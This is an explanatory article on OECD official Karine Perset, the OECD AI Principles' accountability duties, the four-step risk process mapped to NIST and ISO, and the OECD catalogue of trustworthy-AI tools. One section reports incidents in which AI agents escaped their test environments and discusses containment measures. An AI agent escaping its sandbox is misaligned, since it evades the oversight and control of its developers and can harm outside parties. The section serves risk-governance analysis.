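# Karine Perset and the OECD Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI

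## Perset's role and her account of accountability

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. In May 2019 its Council adopted the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles. The Council revised the Recommendation's definition of an AI system in November 2023 and much of the remaining text in May 2024. Since February 2020 the OECD has also run OECD.AI, an online observatory that collects national AI policies, data and guidance.

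Karine Perset runs that observatory. She has presented two OECD instruments as ways to put the Principles into practice: a 2023 report that sets out a four-step process for managing risk, and a public catalogue of tools and metrics that help make AI trustworthy. The OECD calls AI systems "trustworthy" if they respect the Principles.

Perset, who is Franco-American, previously advised the committee through which governments take part in ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. She was also counsellor to the OECD's director for science and technology. The programme for *Enabling accountability for trustworthy AI*, a seminar the OECD held with Slovenia in November 2021, lists her as head of the AI unit. By April 2025 she was acting head of the whole division for AI and emerging digital technologies, according to *Karine Perset* (2025), a contributor page of the Singapore Conference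 on AI (SCAI). In August 2026 TIME's *Karine Perset* (2026), part of the magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, gave her title as deputy head. The OECD's *Karine Perset*, her biography at OECD.AI, gives the same title and adds that she is responsible for the Global Partnership on AI, with its network of experts, and for a forum on emerging technologies.

TIME credits Perset with overseeing the Principles. The OECD describes a more collective process. More than 50 experts from government, business, unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. A committee of government delegates then turned their work into a draft, which the Council adopted. The two accounts are compatible, since Perset belongs to the secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, and the governments are responsible for the result. But her opinions and the OECD's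 texts are different kinds of evidence about what accountability means.

### What the Principles ask for

Five of the Principles concern AI systems themselves. In their 2024 form they are:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet.
- Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy included.
- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it harms should have enough information to challenge its output.
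- Robustness, security and safety, under misuse and adverse conditions as well as in normal use.
- Accountability.

Five further recommendations address governments and cover research funding, the supply of data and computing, regulation, skills and international co-operation.

An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment and are expected to do their best to follow it. Perset defended this approach in *Evolving with innovation*, a May 2024 OECD blog post she wrote with Juraj Čorba, Yoichi Iida and Audrey Plonk. They argued that countries differ in culture and economic make-up, and that a non-binding text lets each government adapt the Principles to its own conditions at a pace it can manage. By then 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the Principles, and a binding text might well have drawn fewer.

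The Principles do not explain how to comply with them. They contain no threshold for fairness and no test for robustness, and many of the duties are to be applied in ways that suit the context and the state of the art. A bank that wants its lending model to be fair will learn from them that fairness matters, but not which of several incompatible measures of fairness to compute. Perset and her co-authors conceded that the "Principles alone cannot shape trustworthy AI" and pointed readers to the observatory's resources, including the catalogue. They also called the Principles a "critical checklist", which seems generous because the text has so few items that a company could tick off.

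### Who has to answer, and at what stage

Accountability falls on "AI actors", which the OECD defines as people and organisations with an active role in the life of an AI system, including those that deploy or operate it. "Stakeholders" is a broader term that also includes people who are only affected by a system. Someone whose loan application is rejected by an algorithm is a stakeholder but not an AI actor, so they are not accountable for the algorithm.

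In *OECD & Trustworthy AI*, a set of slides for a talk at the Lisbon Council, Perset (2022) gave examples of actors: data collectors and processors, developers who build a model, integrators who fit it into a working product, and operators who run it. She also counted end-users and stakeholders in general as actors, which is looser than the official definition. Her worked example was credit scoring. Such a system takes in a person's profile and past loans along with data on similar people, applies a statistical model, and produces a score and a recommendation. Human bankers may be more or less involved in what happens next.

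Accountability is difficult in this example because several actors contribute to the outcome. If the system refuses creditworthy people from one district, the fault could lie in the records a data supplier sold, the developer's choice of model, or the bank's decision to let the recommendation stand without review. Each organisation's action may still be defensible on its own terms.

The OECD's way of dividing this up is the AI system lifecycle, which since 2024 has had seven phases:

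1. planning and design
2. collecting and processing data
3. building a model, or adapting an existing one to a particular task
4. testing and validation
5. deployment
6. operation and monitoring
7. retirement

The phases can overlap and repeat. The OECD's 2019 version had four phases. It combined the first three items of the present list into a single phase, "design, data and models", and treated retirement only as a possible decision during operation. The present list also adds the adaptation of existing models, while the 2019 version covered only model building. A company that fine-tunes a model bought from someone else now has an explicit place in the lifecycle.

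### The accountability principle before and after 2024

The 2019 accountability principle was a single sentence stating that AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respect of the other principles, based on "their roles, the context, and consistent with the state of art".

That sentence is now the first paragraph of the current principle, almost unchanged, and two more paragraphs follow it. Under the second, on traceability, actors should keep track of the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system so that somebody can later analyse its outputs and respond to inquiries. Under the third, they should manage risk systematically and continuously, from planning to retirement, as far as their role, the context and their ability to act allow. They should also practise responsible business conduct, the OECD's term for its standards on how companies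 should deal with harm connected to their business, and co-operate with suppliers and users.

The OECD's 2019 text already included the duties of traceability and risk management, but under robustness, security and safety. The 2024 revision moved both to accountability, which the OECD describes in its notes on the revision as the most appropriate place for them.

The transfer changed the purpose of the duties. It did not make them more binding or change who bears them, since both versions address AI actors. In both versions the traceability paragraph opens with "To this end". In 2019 that end was a system that is robust, secure and safe. Now it is accountability for all of the principles, so a company has reason to keep records that would let an outsider check for discrimination as well as malfunction.

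The 2019 text named privacy, digital security, safety and bias as risks. The current one also lists human rights more broadly, labour rights and intellectual property. Both lists are only examples, so a careful company could always have considered other risks. But a hiring tool that works as designed while undermining labour rights fits more easily under the current principle than under "robustness".

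Digital Policy Alert, an outside project that tracks digital regulation, matches 74 kinds of regulatory requirement to the OECD principles and had to revise some of those matches after the update. It moved requirements on risk assessment, management, monitoring, disclosure and notification to accountability, and reported that this led to one major shift in its findings.

Neither version of the principle specifies whom an AI actor must answer to or sets a consequence for failure. The reference to "responses to inquiry" leaves open who might inquire. National law can fill these gaps. Where it does not, accountability under the Principles is close to a duty to be ready to explain oneself.

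### Perset's argument in her own words

Perset's earliest statement on these matters is *Policy experiments are important to provide controlled and transparent AI systems*, an undated interview from before November 2021 by the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch body that studies the effects of technology on society. She focuses on the step "from principles to action" and mentions three types of tools that the OECD had developed for this: process-oriented, technical and educational. She does not use the word "accountability".

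She also said that the controls on an AI system should depend on its level of risk, which somebody has to gauge first. An AI that doses chemicals at a water treatment plant poses very different risks from a video recommendation engine for children. A voluntary code of ethics without hard enforcement may be enough for low-risk systems, but for high-risk ones governments will have to require stronger corporate governance, with clear rules on disclosure and compliance. This position is more demanding than the non-binding Principles might suggest.

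She advised moving slowly on regulation, though, because she thought strict early rules could block work that makes a technology safer, such as bias detection. She preferred policy experiments, which governments can evaluate and then expand or abandon. When asked for best practices, she named Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and Japan's guidelines on using AI, but declined to call either "best" because the field was too young. Her caution was reasonable at the time, but it gave companies in the high-risk group little guidance.

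Perset made a more definite proposal in her Lisbon slides of December 2022. She recommended the OECD's existing rules on responsible business conduct as an "effective option for accountability" that would not stifle innovation. Fifty countries already used the rules, which applied to companies of all sizes that operate internationally. They included due diligence on human rights, the process by which a company finds, prevents, reduces and accounts for harm linked to its business. They also provided for enforcement and dispute settlement, which partly addresses the weakness in the accountability principle by giving an injured party somewhere to take a complaint.

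Perset described the idea as "high returns for minimal effort". The high returns are plausible, but she seems to have understated the effort, since the sectors she named as already covered were minerals, agriculture and finance, and the same slides list due diligence for AI as a separate OECD project. Seventeen months later, the Council added responsible business conduct to the accountability principle. Nothing shows that Perset's advocacy caused this, but the change was in the direction she had recommended.

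The slides also presented the sequence of define, assess, treat and govern two months before it appeared in the OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI*, published in February 2023. The Principles still placed risk management under robustness at the time, but the OECD's page about the report described it as the means of achieving accountability. According to the page, each actor is accountable according to its role, context and ability to act, and therefore has to manage risk from planning through to monitoring. The OECD had thus linked the two ideas more than a year before its Council changed the formal text.

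Perset gave much the same answer in March 2024, when TechCrunch, a technology news site, asked her how to build AI responsibly. She said that it depends on the context and that actors have to manage risk through the whole lifecycle, and she cited the 2023 report in support.

The evidence does not support treating *Advancing accountability in AI* as Perset's own report. EconPapers lists the OECD as sole author, and the OECD's page for the report credits no individual, so its wording should be attributed to the organisation. Other OECD publications do name individuals. *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, a 2019 book, lists Perset, Nishigata and Aranda as core authors and Perset as overall editor and co-ordinator. A later OECD report by Russo, Oder and colleagues credits her with strategic direction and editing. For *Advancing accountability in AI*, the evidence establishes only that she led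 the AI unit when it came out, presented its four steps in advance and recommended it afterwards.

Perset has consistently been concerned with shared rules across borders. At the November 2021 seminar, she sat on the panel about making risk assessment compatible internationally. In *AI Governance and the Role of the OECD* (2024), she and Sheehan, the OECD's director for science and technology, warned that fragmented national rules would bring legal complexity and high costs for business. A podcast host's summary of her views, in The Road to Accountable AI's *Karine Perset* (2025), adds the safety argument that countries share the risks and may repeat one another's mistakes because the same algorithms are spreading through every sector.

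Her most direct statement about accountability is also her most recent. "Accountability is not only for whether a system works," she told TIME in August 2026; it also concerns whether the system respects everything in the other principles. The more capable and autonomous systems become, she went on, "the more rests on that". (The article also mentions minimising risks to humanity, but that is the journalist's paraphrase.)

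The first half of the quotation restates what the accountability principle has contained since 2019. The second half is Perset's own, and she gives no reason for it in the published quotation. One possible reason is that a banker who reviews every credit score can catch the model's errors before they affect the customer. Without that review, the safeguards have to come from the people who designed, tested and monitor the system, so their records and risk management matter more.

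Autonomy also makes the principle harder to apply. The duty to manage risk depends on an actor's "ability to act", and a company that runs a highly autonomous system built by someone else may have little ability to foresee or correct what it does. Read literally, the principle would reduce that company's duty as the danger grows. The 2024 text partly addresses this problem. It calls for operators, developers and suppliers to co-operate on risk and, under the robustness principle, for mechanisms, as appropriate, that let people override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm. Whether these measures work depends on what each company does at each phase of the lifecycle, and the Principles offer no procedure for determining that.

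## The four-step risk process and its links to NIST and ISO

The OECD drew the four steps of *Advancing accountability in AI* (define, assess, treat and govern) mainly from three existing frameworks:

- the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in January 2023
- ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard on risk management, which is not specific to AI
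- the OECD's own guidance on due diligence, which covers companies in every industry

The steps therefore outline what risk managers already did, more than they set out a new method for AI. The OECD calls them an "interoperability framework". Interoperability here means that frameworks agree enough for a company to use its work under one to meet the requirements of another.

### The steps applied to a credit-scoring system

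Perset used a credit-scoring example to explain what an AI system is, and the same example can illustrate the four steps. The bank's figures and decisions here are invented. Some of its tasks come from the OECD's more detailed advice for companies, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026).

In the Define step, an organisation sets the scope, context and criteria of its risk management. It lists the actors and stakeholders for each phase of the system's lifecycle and decides which of the OECD AI Principles are at stake. The bank would write down that the system scores applications for personal loans, that one outside firm built the model and another supplied the data, and that fairness and explainability matter most. It also needs to record a criterion for failure. Suppose it decides that the share of creditworthy people whom the model wrongly refuses may not differ between districts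 by more than two percentage points.

To assess, the organisation looks for risks, works out how each could arise, and estimates its likelihood and severity. Suppose the bank finds that the model wrongly refuses 4% of creditworthy applicants across the city but 9% in one district. The gap is five percentage points, so the system fails the bank's criterion. The bank has to estimate these rates because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could do this by approving a small random sample of applicants the model would refuse.

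The OECD asks for this analysis at individual, aggregate and societal levels, because small risks can add up. For one creditworthy applicant, the extra chance of a wrongful refusal is five in a hundred. If 8,000 creditworthy people apply from the district each year, about 400 more of them are refused than would be at the city-wide rate. Over several years the district gets less credit and has fewer repayment records, which could make the next model worse there. The bank should end up with a ranked list of risks and the evidence for each.

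Treating a risk means stopping, preventing or mitigating the harm, in proportion to its likelihood and scope. The bank could stop automatic refusals in the district immediately, correct the faulty records before anyone trains the next model, and meanwhile send borderline cases to a human banker. It should record the measures it chose, who must carry them out and by when, and then test whether the gap has closed.

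The govern step runs alongside the other three. It covers building a culture of risk management, monitoring and reviewing the process, keeping records, and consulting and informing the people concerned. The bank would make a senior manager responsible, check the gap every month and publish a summary. Without this step, the bank could easily set the two-point limit and then ignore it.

An organisation should go through the steps in every phase of the lifecycle, using the results of each step to inform the others, because different phases produce different risks and involve different actors. For privacy, for example, a passage of the 2026 Guidance based partly on the 2023 report separates risks in the data, such as someone deliberately corrupting the training set, from risks in the model, which depend on how much access an attacker has. Other risks involve both, as when an outsider works out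 from the model's answers whether a particular person's records were in the training data. Staff can also compromise privacy by mistake while using the system. A bank that assessed privacy only when it bought the data would miss most of these risks.

### Where the frameworks match and where they do not

NIST's framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The ISO 31000 process runs from establishing the context through assessing and treating risk to monitoring and reporting it. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, applies that process to AI. The OECD's due diligence process has six steps, and the last is remediation, meaning repair or compensation for people a company has harmed.

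The table mostly follows the glossary of the 2026 Guidance, in which the OECD compared the terms. The "govern" row also draws on the OECD's description of that step and on the ISO clauses about the same activities.

| OECD four-step process | NIST AI RMF | ISO 31000 | OECD due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Map | Scope, context and criteria | Step 2: identify adverse impacts |
| Assess | Measure | Risk assessment | Step 2: assess adverse impacts |
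| Treat | Manage | Risk treatment | Step 3: cease, prevent and mitigate |
| Govern | Govern | Integration into the organisation; communication and consultation; monitoring and review; recording and reporting | Step 1: embed in policies; Step 4: track; Step 5: communicate |
| No separate step | Partly under manage (response and recovery) | No separate step | Step 6: provide for or co-operate in remediation |

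The last row shows the most important mismatch. The bank in the example could complete all four steps, close the gap between districts and still do nothing for the 400 people it had already refused. Under the OECD's due diligence, a company that caused or contributed to harm should also help put it right. NIST's manage function includes plans to respond to incidents and recover from them, but a company can recover from an incident without compensating anyone.

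The frameworks also define risk differently. NIST and ISO include positive as well as negative consequences, while OECD due diligence defines risk as the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society. NIST also allows a company to transfer or accept a risk. For example, a bank could transfer its own risk by insuring itself against discrimination claims, but this would not help its applicants.

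Due diligence also covers harm linked to a company through its suppliers and customers, whereas the other frameworks concentrate on the organisation's own operations, products and services.

Even the one-to-one matches are less exact than the table suggests. In the glossary, the OECD pairs "assess" with NIST's "measure" function. But in the main text of the same Guidance, which lists related provisions for each due-diligence step, the NIST entries for identifying and assessing harm come from "map" and "govern", and "measure" appears only later, under tracking results. Both placements make sense, since a bank, for example, measures unfairness once to find it and again to check that a remedy worked. A compliance officer would be wrong to use either list as a conversion table, and the OECD warns that its lists are "not an equivalency framework".

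### How similar the frameworks are

The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (2023) reported that all the frameworks it covered follow a "similar and sometimes functionally equivalent" process. The expert group behind this work had planned to include frameworks from NIST, ISO, the engineers' association IEEE, the European Union and its standards bodies, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the OECD itself. According to the OECD, the group would first match each framework to the four steps, then compare concepts and terms one level below those steps and look for gaps.

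The top-level match with NIST and ISO 31000 is not very informative, because the OECD built the four steps from those two frameworks. Agreement from the IEEE or the Council of Europe is better evidence, but it is still limited, because almost any sensible method of managing risk involves finding problems and then dealing with them.

The differences one level down are more useful for a company to know. Caira (2023), an OECD economist, reported in *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks* that most of them concern the govern step. For example, monitoring is a separate step in ISO 31000, but the OECD's glossary describes it as part of internal governance in NIST's framework. Two companies may therefore do the same monthly check and file it under different headings, which is inconvenient but doesn't mean they disagree about safety. Differences over remedy and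 responsibility for suppliers are more serious because they change what a company owes to other people.

### Perset's case for interoperability

Perset told her Lisbon audience in December 2022 that it was urgent to make AI safeguards work together internationally. According to her slides, AI is global and affects everyone, and both too much and too little regulation would cause problems. Governments therefore had to seek both the right balance and interoperability while the "window of opportunity" was open. The timing matters because governments can align draft laws more easily than laws already in force.

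At a Council of Europe webinar in February 2023, Perset also gave a practical reason for finding what AI initiatives had in common. Biometric Update's *AI risk management evolves. Now it has to interoperate* reported that she thought governments were "very much going in the same direction" but noted the many national, regional and international initiatives. She expected that businesses would have to implement them, and that many of these businesses would know little about risk management of any kind, let alone for AI.

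Interoperability seems to lower costs. A bank that lends in three countries can reuse its list of actors and its test results if all three regulators accept the same basic sequence of steps. It is less clear that interoperability makes the bank's customers safer. The three countries could agree on every step and still require different measures of fairness, or give refused applicants different rights of appeal. A shared process also doesn't prevent them from all adopting a weak standard.

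Perset's slides also matched OECD projects to the four steps. The OECD's framework for classifying AI systems goes with "define". It describes a system by its effects on people and planet, economic context, data, model and task, which is roughly what the bank needs to record at the start. Approaches to risk assessment go with "assess". The catalogue of tools and metrics probably belongs with "treat", since many tools are meant to reduce a risk already found, though its metrics would be at least as useful for assessment. The catalogue's place in the process is evidently not fixed, because the OECD's 2026 Guidance mentions it under the first due-diligence step, as an example of a collaborative initiative companies might join.

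### What the 2026 Guidance adds

Two OECD committees approved the Guidance on 26 January 2026, and the OECD released it the next month at a summit in India. According to the OECD, all its members back the Guidance, along with 17 partner governments and the European Union. It is voluntary, but National Contact Points, the government offices that handle complaints under the OECD's rules for multinational companies, can draw on it when they consider those complaints.

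The OECD addresses the Guidance to three groups of companies. One supplies inputs such as data, computing power and capital, another designs, builds, deploys or operates AI systems, and the last consists of ordinary businesses that use them. For all three, the duties depend on how a company is involved in a harm:

- A company that causes harm should stop it and provide a remedy.
- A company that contributes to harm should end its contribution, help with the remedy and press its business partners to change.
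- A company with only a direct link to harm, through a business partner, should use its influence on that partner.

The OECD gives the example of a company that buys labelled images to develop a skin cancer detector. The supplier's workers report that the graphic images have harmed their mental health, and the supplier offers them no support. The developer is directly linked to this harm, though it did not cause or contribute to it. If it keeps buying the images and takes no action, it may come to contribute to the harm. A careful company could account for this in the four-step process by listing the image labellers as stakeholders, but the steps do not specify the extent of its responsibility to them.

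The OECD acknowledges that a company has limited influence over its business partners. Leaving a partner is a last resort and sometimes impossible, because only a handful of companies make general-purpose AI models or the chips that run them. A small bank that builds its scoring system on one of those models, for example, has little leverage over its supplier. If the bank can't leave, the OECD recommends that it report the problem internally, keep monitoring it and later revisit the decision to stay.

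Civil society groups had lobbied for a stronger text. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network that monitors how companies follow OECD standards, called the guidance's failure to identify AI's many human and environmental risks "a serious gap". It wanted lists and worked examples of harm to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. It also objected that the OECD did not warn about repressive governments as users of AI, or spell out where other standards fall short on remedy and consultation. But it welcomed the six steps, the coverage of the whole supply chain and the emphasis on engaging people affected by AI.

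The OECD's answer is that the Guidance "takes a risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen", and a fixed list of risks would date quickly. The Guidance does name some high-risk uses, including credit scoring, and gives examples such as data centres that drain local water supplies and biased recommendations that cancel thousands of families' benefits. Still, I think most readers would agree that OECD Watch has the stronger argument when it comes to small companies. A large bank has staff who can draw up their own list of risks, but a firm of ten people will mostly look for risks that somebody has already written down.

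The OECD has also promised an online tool for comparing AI frameworks, which its expert group had planned since 2023. A notice from Australia's National Contact Point (AusNCP), *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), gave the launch date as the week of 29 June to 3 July 2026. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global* (2026) recorded the launch of a comparison tool on 1 July, but it seems to be a different one. It compares 20 due-diligence policies against the six steps, and the Croatian National Contact Point for Responsible Business Conduct's *OECD Launches New Tool for Comparing Due Diligence Policies* (2026) describes it as covering responsible business conduct in general and does not mention AI. In early December, OECD.AI's menu of tools still had no entry for comparing AI risk frameworks. The AI tool was apparently late, and companies had to rely on the printed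 lists.

### AI agents that left their test environments

Developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, often have no record comparable to the thousands of past loans a bank can study before it estimates a risk. In the OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (4 December 2026), Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé discuss recent incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their test environments. The post gives its authors' views, not the OECD's.

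The four-step process applies to such incidents because testing is a phase of the lifecycle. The define step would help only if the developer counted outsiders whom an escaped agent could harm as stakeholders in an internal test. The OECD also warns in its 2026 Guidance that two AI systems may be harmless separately but dangerous when they interact without guardrails. That warning gives developers a reason to test whether their agents can reach one another.

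The process runs into trouble at the assessment step. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé point out that the usual methods require estimates of likelihood and severity, which nobody can make with confidence for many new AI risks. There is little historical evidence, the models change quickly, and their behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict what they do afterwards. This also makes treatment difficult, because it is supposed to be in proportion to likelihood. A developer who guesses that an escape is very unlikely can justify weak containment, and has no data to check the guess against.

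Some of the OECD's later advice avoids this problem because it doesn't require a precise probability. The OECD says companies should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, set a high bar for putting it back into use, and monitor severe but unlikely risks alongside mild and common ones. The instruction to cease development is weaker because it applies only once significant harm is imminent or severe harm is under way, which may be too late with agents.

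The blog post recommends a different emphasis, taken from a guide that three researchers wrote with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila: reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and keep the capacity to adapt. The advice is for policymakers, but a developer could apply it in the treat step by cutting off internet access during tests, blocking communication between agents and limiting how many run at once. The developer would then set the strength of those controls by how much damage an escape could do, and would not weaken them on the assumption that an escape is unlikely, because nobody knows the probability.

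## How the catalogue collects, classifies and removes tools

By 2021 there were plenty of tools for making AI trustworthy, such as software that measures an unfair gap in a bank's lending model and methods for closing it, but companies had trouble finding and comparing them. The OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021) described efforts to implement the Principles as "scattered" and information about tools as often sparse and hard to find. The OECD proposed a common framework for describing tools, which later became the structure of a public database.

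### From framework to catalogue

A working group of experts from government, business, unions and universities began with a survey in June 2020 and received 75 submissions, 51% of them from the private sector. The submissions were too varied to compare. According to the OECD blog post *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?*, some were AI applications with a particular goal, such as detecting fraud or disease, and others were reports with little practical advice. The group therefore kept only tools, meaning instruments and methods that others could reuse.

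The framework describes each tool under seven headings:

- description: its name, purpose and links
- origin: who made it, where and when
- category: technical, procedural or educational, and the type of tool within that class
- scope: target users, policy areas and lifecycle stages
- alignment with the OECD AI Principles and the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI
- potential for adoption: its maturity and licence, and the skills, data and money it takes to use
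- incentives: the expected benefits and any means of enforcement

None of these headings covers quality, which the OECD said the framework was not designed to assess. A bank could use the framework to learn which of two fairness toolkits is free and which needs more expertise, but not which finds bias better. Much of the information also comes from interested parties. In the report's seven worked examples, the organisations that created the tools categorised them and estimated the resources needed.

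The catalogue probably opened in early 2023, though the exact date is unclear. In her slides of 6 December 2022, Perset expected a launch that month or in January, "TBC". The experts who developed the catalogue completed their mandate in early 2023, according to the OECD's page *Working Group on Tools & Accountability*. By October 2023, the software vendor Lumenova AI (2023) was announcing that the catalogue included its product. A few records have upload dates as early as 1 November 2022, so staff were presumably adding records before the catalogue opened.

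### Submissions from people

Anyone can submit a tool, whether or not they made it. The OECD's online form allows a description of up to 80 words and requires at least one link, for example to a website or code repository. Contributors must also give an email address and state their relation to the tool. The remaining fields largely follow the 2021 framework.

Metrics have a separate form with confusing instructions. The OECD defines a metric there as something that "aims to leverage a tool for trustworthy AI" in a specific context, such as fraud prevention. That describes a use case, and the OECD may have copied the text from its form for use cases. A contributor who took it literally would submit a use case instead of a metric.

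### Popular projects from GitHub

The OECD also finds technical tools automatically on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. According to the catalogue's FAQ, the OECD's software retrieves AI projects, keeps the popular ones and submits them to the catalogue. ChatGPT then labels each project by AI principle, purpose, lifecycle stage and target user. The labels are reviewed afterwards, but the OECD does not specify who reviews them or how often they are corrected.

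The OECD measures the popularity of GitHub projects by their stars and forks. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and fork it to make a copy they can change. The OECD gives two thresholds for popularity on the same page: the 99th percentile (the top 1%) in one passage, and the 90th percentile (the top 10%) "for each AI principle" in another. The two figures might refer to different pools of projects, or one might be out of date. Without an explanation, nobody outside the OECD can reproduce the selection.

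A high count of stars and forks shows that many programmers have noticed a project, and more of them have probably had a chance to find its bugs. Filtering by this count is an easy way to exclude code that almost nobody uses, but a high count does not show that the method is sound or suits a particular job. For example, a fairness toolkit with 10,000 stars might compare approval rates between districts when a bank needs to compare how often creditworthy applicants are wrongly refused.

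Selecting tools by popularity also favours older projects, which have had more time to collect stars, and projects from companies that already have a large audience of developers. The OECD noted in 2021 that a sizeable share of the technical tools in its survey came from large companies such as IBM, Google and Microsoft. A good tool for testing loan decisions in one small country could easily fall below either threshold.

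### Metrics from Papers with Code

The OECD found new metrics through Papers with Code, a free website that linked research papers to their code and ranked AI systems by their results. The OECD's software retrieved papers on AI, identified the metrics in them, and published both in the catalogue, with the papers as use cases. ChatGPT labelled some of the fields in these entries too.

Meta's Papers with Code site shut down in July 2025, but its data remain public, according to Coursera. CodeSOTA, a competing service, says in its *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* that nobody maintains the old interface that let other software query the site. People can browse a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, has been rebuilding the original service with AI agents that read papers and generate rankings, starting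 with a small selection of high-impact papers.

The OECD has not announced a replacement source for the catalogue, and its FAQ still describes Papers with Code as a working one. The entry for "equal performance", a measure of whether a model is equally accurate for different groups of patients, suggests that the feed had problems even before the shutdown. Its use cases list a paper on forecasting company earnings five times and one on dividing images into segments another five, though neither is obviously related to the metric. The latest uploads date from 26 September 2025, two months after the shutdown, but they repeat papers that the catalogue already listed in 2024, so the software was probably reusing stored records.

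### Partners

The OECD lists NIST first among the catalogue's partners, and Perset's slides presented the catalogue as a project "with US NIST", but neither the list nor the slides explain what NIST contributes. The role of the UK's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques is clearer. The British government and industry compiled it from examples of how businesses apply such tools and what benefits and limitations they find. These examples are a useful addition because most of the catalogue's descriptions come from the tools' makers.

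In 2024 the AI Standards Hub, a British project that tracks standards for AI, began adding standards from its database to the catalogue and promised to add more as they came out. Khullar explained in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue* that the transfer covers only published standards that focus on AI, which leaves out drafts and standards on related matters such as cybersecurity and software engineering. A company preparing for the EU's AI Act would therefore have to look in the Hub's full database for the European standards still under development.

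Other partners include the European Commission, the non-profit Partnership on AI and a University of Tokyo institute. Duke University students also contributed under Lee Tiedrich, who later co-wrote the OECD blog post about escaped AI agents.

### Three classes of tool, with examples

The OECD sorts tools into the three classes from the 2021 report:

- Technical tools deal with problems such as bias, robustness and security in the system itself. The AI Bias Auditing Tool, which the OECD added in November 2026, is a Python program for beginners. The user uploads a table of decisions and chooses a sensitive attribute and an outcome. The program then calculates each group's approval rate and the difference between groups.
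- Procedural tools guide an organisation's conduct and include guidelines, codes of conduct and risk management methods. One example is a 13-point checklist for companies in Qatar that use AI with personal data. Each point cites the legal article behind it.
- Educational tools train people or raise awareness. The OECD's entry for GovAI, the Australian government's AI platform, describes a learning environment where public servants can practise with several AI models.

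A tool can belong to more than one class, and standards and certification can be technical or procedural. GovAI has a second entry, as a technical tool, for its hosting and model access services.

The OECD uses "tool" as an umbrella term for "almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy", and it seems to have relaxed even that definition. In June 2026 the catalogue added FlowMS, a system that analyses meter data to help save water in Amazon's buildings. FlowMS doesn't make AI more trustworthy, though it may be a good use of AI. It resembles the applications that the working group set aside in 2020 when it decided to concentrate on reusable tools.

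### What a metric entry contains

A metric is a defined measure, often with a formula. The OECD's entry for word error rate, which measures mistakes in automatic speech recognition, gives this one:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose someone says "please send the report to my office by noon today" and the system writes "please send a report to my office by noon". It replaced one of the ten words and left out another, so the error rate is 2/10, or 20%.

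The entry also explains that the metric matters for trustworthy AI because a developer can compare error rates in quiet and noisy rooms, or between groups of speakers, to find where the system is weak. The entry does not set an acceptable error rate, which would be lower for a medical record than for a shopping list.

The labels are not always consistent. The catalogue links word error rate to robustness and transparency. But the OECD's entry for character error rate, which applies the same kind of count to letters and spaces, links it to safety and robustness. Someone searching for safety metrics could therefore find character error rate but miss word error rate. Such labelling choices also affect research on the catalogue, since *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) adopted the OECD's labels for tools without recoding them.

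"Use case" has two meanings in the catalogue. For a metric, it is usually a research paper. For a tool, it is a user's account of what happened when they tried it, which could be more informative than the maker's description. But users have to volunteer these accounts. The OECD's page for the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit, a guide to assessing risks to individuals, has no accounts, only an invitation to write the first.

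### Searching by principle, stage and user

The tool list has filter panels for type, origin and scope. A data scientist at the bank who wants to test the lending model before release could choose technical tools, then fairness as the objective, "verify & validate" as the lifecycle stage and data scientists as the target users. "Objective" is roughly the catalogue's word for a principle. A manager there might instead choose procedural tools for planning and design, with executive management as the target users.

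Filtering only works if the entries have the right labels. Of 20 tools that the OECD added between 12 October and 12 November 2026, only five showed a lifecycle stage in the list. The AI Bias Auditing Tool was not among those five, so the data scientist's search by stage might miss it. Users are less likely to miss tools if they start with the objective alone and add other filters only when there are too many results to read.

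The metrics might help the bank more. The entry for equal performance distinguishes several versions, including equal sensitivity, which in lending would mean that the model approves the same share of creditworthy applicants in every district. This restates the bank's own criterion. The entry also warns that equalising sensitivity by lowering the threshold for one group produces more false positives, which for the bank would be loans to people who cannot repay them.

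### Updates and removal

Twice a year the OECD encourages organisations to submit new tools and update their entries. Its advisory bodies for business, trade unions and civil society help with the review. The OECD says it will remove any entry that goes two years without an update.

The removal rule, as written, is now stricter than the OECD's original plan. In 2021 the OECD intended to remove a tool after two years with "no response or updates", so a maker could have kept a listing by confirming that it was still correct. The FAQ now mentions only updates. The rule could therefore remove a good standard that needs no changes for several years, or a project collected from GitHub whose makers don't know it is listed. It should clear out neglected entries, but a poor tool can stay indefinitely if its owner keeps it updated.

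### What the OECD checks

The OECD gives contradictory accounts of whether it vets submissions. According to the FAQ, the Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity", and the OECD also promises on the submission form to vet them before publication. But according to the disclaimer at the bottom of the same FAQ page, the tools and metrics are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries".

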